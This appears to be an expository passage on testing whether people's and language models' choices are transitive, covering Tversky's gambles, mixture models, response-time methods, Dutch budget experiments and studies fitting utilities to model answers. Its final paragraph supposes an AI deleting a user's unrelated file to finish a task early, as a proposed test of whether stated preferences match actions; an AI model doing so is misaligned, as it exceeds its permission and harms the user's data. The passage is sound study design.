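Tversky's participants often changed their answers when a choice was repeated, so he treated the option they chose most often as the one they preferred. His criterion, *weak stochastic transitivity*, requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Almost all his participants violated this criterion at least once, according to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023).

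### Changing rankings and making mistakes

Regenwetter and colleagues object that majority choices can be circular even when every choice follows a ranking. They imagine a professor who meets a student three days a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. She ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

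They prefer a *mixture model*, in which a person has a ranking on every occasion but may have different rankings on different occasions. Write P(A, B) for the share of occasions on which the person chooses A over B. The person prefers both A to B and B to C on at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1 of all occasions, and must then also prefer A to C. So

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

This is a *triangle inequality*. Five options give 20 such inequalities, and any choice frequencies that satisfy all of them fit some mixture of rankings. The full list of conditions grows to 910 for six options and at least 488 million for eight, so testing the model this way quickly becomes impractical as options are added.

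| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority test | Triangle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who minimises her walk | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Passes |
| Fixed ranking, with mistakes | 90% | 90% | 70% | Passes | Fails |
| Tosses a coin every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | Passes | Passes |
| Circular preferences, with mistakes | 90% | 90% | 10% | Fails | Fails |

Regenwetter and colleagues use the figures in the second row for another professor, whose rationality they question because no mixture of rankings could produce those figures. But someone who always ranks the places A, B, C would produce the same figures if they chose wrongly 10 per cent of the time in two of the pairs and 30 per cent in the third. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a similar example, inspired by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum. Birnbaum has used models in which a person's preferences stay fixed during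 a session and each pair has its own error rate. His comment *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the mixture model with another way of analysing such choices.

Choice frequencies picked at random are less likely to pass the triangle test than the majority test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, calculate that with three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of frequencies pass the triangle test and three quarters pass the majority test. With Tversky's five gambles, 5 per cent pass the triangle test and about 12 per cent pass the majority test.

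### Tversky's data and a new experiment

Tversky chose the eight participants in his main experiment from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to inconsistent choices. Six of the eight broke at least one triangle inequality. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate of how often someone would choose each gamble, and Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for just one person, with another on the borderline. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne had also found only one significant violation of the majority rule. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusions, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that it didn't consider mixture models.

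They then tested 18 students without selecting them for inconsistency. Each student faced the gambles in the table, five more with equal expected winnings of $8.80, and five with prizes such as film rentals or coffees. As in Tversky's experiment, the students chose from each pair 20 times, which gave 600 relevant choices per person.

Two of the 54 sets of choices showed statistically significant violations of the inequalities. Chance alone could produce two or three at a 5 per cent threshold, but both violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, so this student may be a genuine exception. The article's results table shows 36 sets that satisfied every inequality, but its text gives 23.

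Regenwetter and colleagues checked the test's power by simulating 1,000 people with choice frequencies drawn at random from those the model excludes. The test rejected 76.6 per cent of them, and none of the 1,000 satisfied all the inequalities by chance.

A person with no stable preferences can still satisfy the mixture model. Someone who tosses a coin on every trial, for example, satisfies every triangle inequality, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is 0.5, which is below the limit of 1. This person behaves exactly like someone who draws one of the 120 rankings at random each time.

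At least one result in the new experiment looks like this. Regenwetter and colleagues divided each set of choices into 20 rounds, each with one answer to every pair, and counted the circular triples. Each round contains ten triples, and someone choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of them circular on average, or 50 over the 20 rounds. One student had 49 circular triples among the gambles with equal expected winnings, yet satisfied every inequality. The student may have been indifferent between the gambles, which the questions didn't allow as an answer.

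Regenwetter and colleagues warn against relying on such counts. The two significant violations had counts of 29 and 46, and some sets of choices with higher counts passed. A high count doesn't prove circular preferences, but a count near 50 is still a reason to doubt that the person has a ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) argue that, with three options, random ways of choosing often produce transitive choices, so a small number of cycles doesn't prove that people have fixed preferences and make occasional mistakes.

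### Using response times to identify noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate noise from real circularity by also measuring how long people take to choose. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Suppose that a person's strength of preference between x and y varies from trial to trial, positive when it favours x and negative when it favours y. The noise averages out to zero, so the average strength is the person's underlying preference.

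The method reveals a preference for x over y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. Quicker choices indicate stronger feelings, so feelings for x above any given strength were at least as common as feelings for y above that strength. The person's average feeling therefore can't favour y.

For example, suppose someone chooses x 14 times and y 6 times. If only five of the x choices but all six y choices took less than a second, the condition fails. The person may usually prefer x slightly but sometimes prefer y strongly, so their average preference could favor either option. If the response times for y had the same distribution as those for x, the condition would hold.

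This also deals with the professor whose ranking depends on the day. Her strength of preference for A over B is the difference between their utilities that day. Each day, the differences for A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to zero, so their averages across days do too. The three averages therefore can't all be positive, even if she prefers A to B on most days, B to C on most days, and C to A on most days.

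Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on choices between lotteries:

| | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per person | 960 | 200 |
| Different pairs | 20 | 10 |
| Times each person saw a pair | 48, in four conditions | 20 |
| Loops with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Circular loops among these | 19% | 14% |

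A loop here is a sequence of three or more lotteries that returns to the first. Multiplying the last two rows suggests that the method identified circular preferences in roughly 4 per cent of all loops in the larger experiment and 8 per cent in the smaller. The other loops might have looked circular because of noise or because the preferences really were circular.

The most common cycle in the larger experiment involved a 9/24 chance of $22.89, a 10/24 chance of $21.62, and an 11/24 chance of $20.35. In this cycle, people preferred the second lottery to the first and the third to the second, each time accepting a prize $1.27 smaller for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, but they preferred the first to the third. The cycle appeared in 28 of the 48 cases where the method revealed all three preferences. If a coin toss had settled each preference, we would expect it in 6. Because this was the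 most common of many possible cycles, some of the excess could be luck, but probably not all of it.

In the smaller experiment, some common cycles ran in the opposite direction. People repeatedly accepted a slightly lower chance of winning for a slightly larger prize, then traded the last gamble directly for the first. Tversky designed his gambles to produce this pattern. A tendency to ignore small differences in probability could explain it, but not the cycle in the larger experiment.

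Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive preferences with noise could explain the revealed cycles. This is true within their framework, but a person might answer quickly for reasons other than a strong preference, such as recognising the pair from an earlier trial. The theorem applies to a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the experiments provide only 12 or 20 answers for each pair in a given condition, so some of the cycles could be due to sampling error.

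Earlier reanalyses of the smaller experiment reached different conclusions from the same choices. One found that models allowing circular preferences best described 7 of the 30 people, while another found that such a model fitted 14 of them well. Some people probably have circular preferences between similar gambles, but nobody has established how many.

### Budget choices by 1,182 adults

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested consistency in a much broader group, 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between points in a blue account and a red account, at prices that changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of that round's two accounts, each with a 50 per cent chance, at €0.25 a point.

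The computer drew the budget lines at random, so many of them crossed. With 25 lines there are 300 pairs, and someone who picked points at random would almost certainly violate GARP somewhere. But a careful person might also make a mistake once in 25 choices. Choi and colleagues therefore used Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, which is the largest fraction to which all the budgets can be scaled so that no violations remain. A score of 1 means the choices are already consistent.

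The shopper with crossing $12 budgets could have bought the other week's basket for $9 each time. Her contradiction disappears if we shrink both budgets to $9, so she scores 9/12, or 0.75.

A score like this should be compared with random choosers' scores, because even very inconsistent choices don't score 0. With the shopper's two budgets, the lowest possible score is 0.5. A shopper who picks a point on each line at random has no violation 8 times out of 9 and averages 0.83 the rest of the time, so her overall average is about 0.98. A score of 0.95 would therefore be below average for random choices on these two budgets. It would be much more impressive with 25 varied lines, which give random choosers many more chances to make a serious mistake. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their design provides a powerful test.

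The researchers found that younger people and people with higher incomes or more education were more consistent. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after they controlled for income, education and occupation. This suggests that the scores reflect something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

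A person can also get a perfect score with a foolish rule, such as always putting everything in the blue account. Her choices are consistent because they maximise the number of blue points. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever she could have got more points in the red account, she gives up a larger prize that she had the same chance of winning.

### Language models with a budget

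Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget problems of this kind to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The problems concerned risk, delayed payments, food, and sharing money. The model's choices were more consistent than those of people in a parallel experiment. Its scores changed little when the researchers varied the randomness of its answers, but they did depend on how the researchers worded the problems.

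The budgets overlapped, so the model could have failed the test. But a high score doesn't show that it weighed the options, because a model following a simple rule, such as always buying equal amounts of both goods or always spending half its budget on each, would also score a perfect 1. The effect of wording is a reason to suspect that the model relied on rules that suited some versions of the problem better than others. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

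### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a range of language models which of two described outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which gives 124,750 possible pairs. Asking about every pair many times would take a lot of computation, so the researchers asked about a subset and fitted a utility function to the answers.

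Their method gives each outcome x a utility that varies at random around an average μₓ, with variance σₓ². The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming one half. The further apart the averages are, compared with the variation, the more reliably the model should choose the better outcome.

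Larger models gave answers that fitted such a utility function more closely. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular, compared with the 25 per cent we would expect if a coin toss settled each preference. This result is informative because the models had many chances to contradict themselves. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and we shouldn't assume the figures hold for later ones.

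The treatment of noise also affects how coherent a model appears. Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always picks the first outcome would then average out to choosing each outcome half the time, and a utility function that rates all outcomes as equally good would fit its answers perfectly.

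We could instead treat the two orders as different situations with the same two options, like two rooms with doors to the same two docks. A model that always picks the first outcome then makes opposite choices in the two orders, so it fails both the weak and the strict criterion. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this sort of position bias as a sign of indifference, since the questions force the model to choose. They may be right, and we can check by making one outcome slightly better and seeing whether the model then picks it in both orders.

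### Stated preferences and actions

In the new gambling experiment and the budget experiment with Dutch adults, people received the result of one of their choices. When a language model states a preference between two outcomes, usually nothing happens as a result. The budget tests of GPT-3.5 and the pairwise questions in *Utility Engineering* therefore measured stated preferences rather than a policy over actions. *Utility Engineering* also reports that when models made decisions in open-ended answers, larger models more often picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility. This shows some agreement between different kinds of answer, but the decisions were still hypothetical.

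In their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues recorded a language model's actions and judged them against a goal they had chosen themselves, so they didn't test whether the actions were coherent under some other goal.

A test of coherence in actions would need to let a model reach the same outcomes from different situations. Suppose a model says it would rather leave a user's files alone than finish a job early. An experimenter could give it two jobs, one with a spreadsheet and one with a computer program. In each, it can finish early only by deleting the same unrelated file. If it deletes the file in one job but not the other, its actions conflict, provided that only the file and the finishing time matter to it. If it deletes the file in both, its actions are consistent but contradict what it said.
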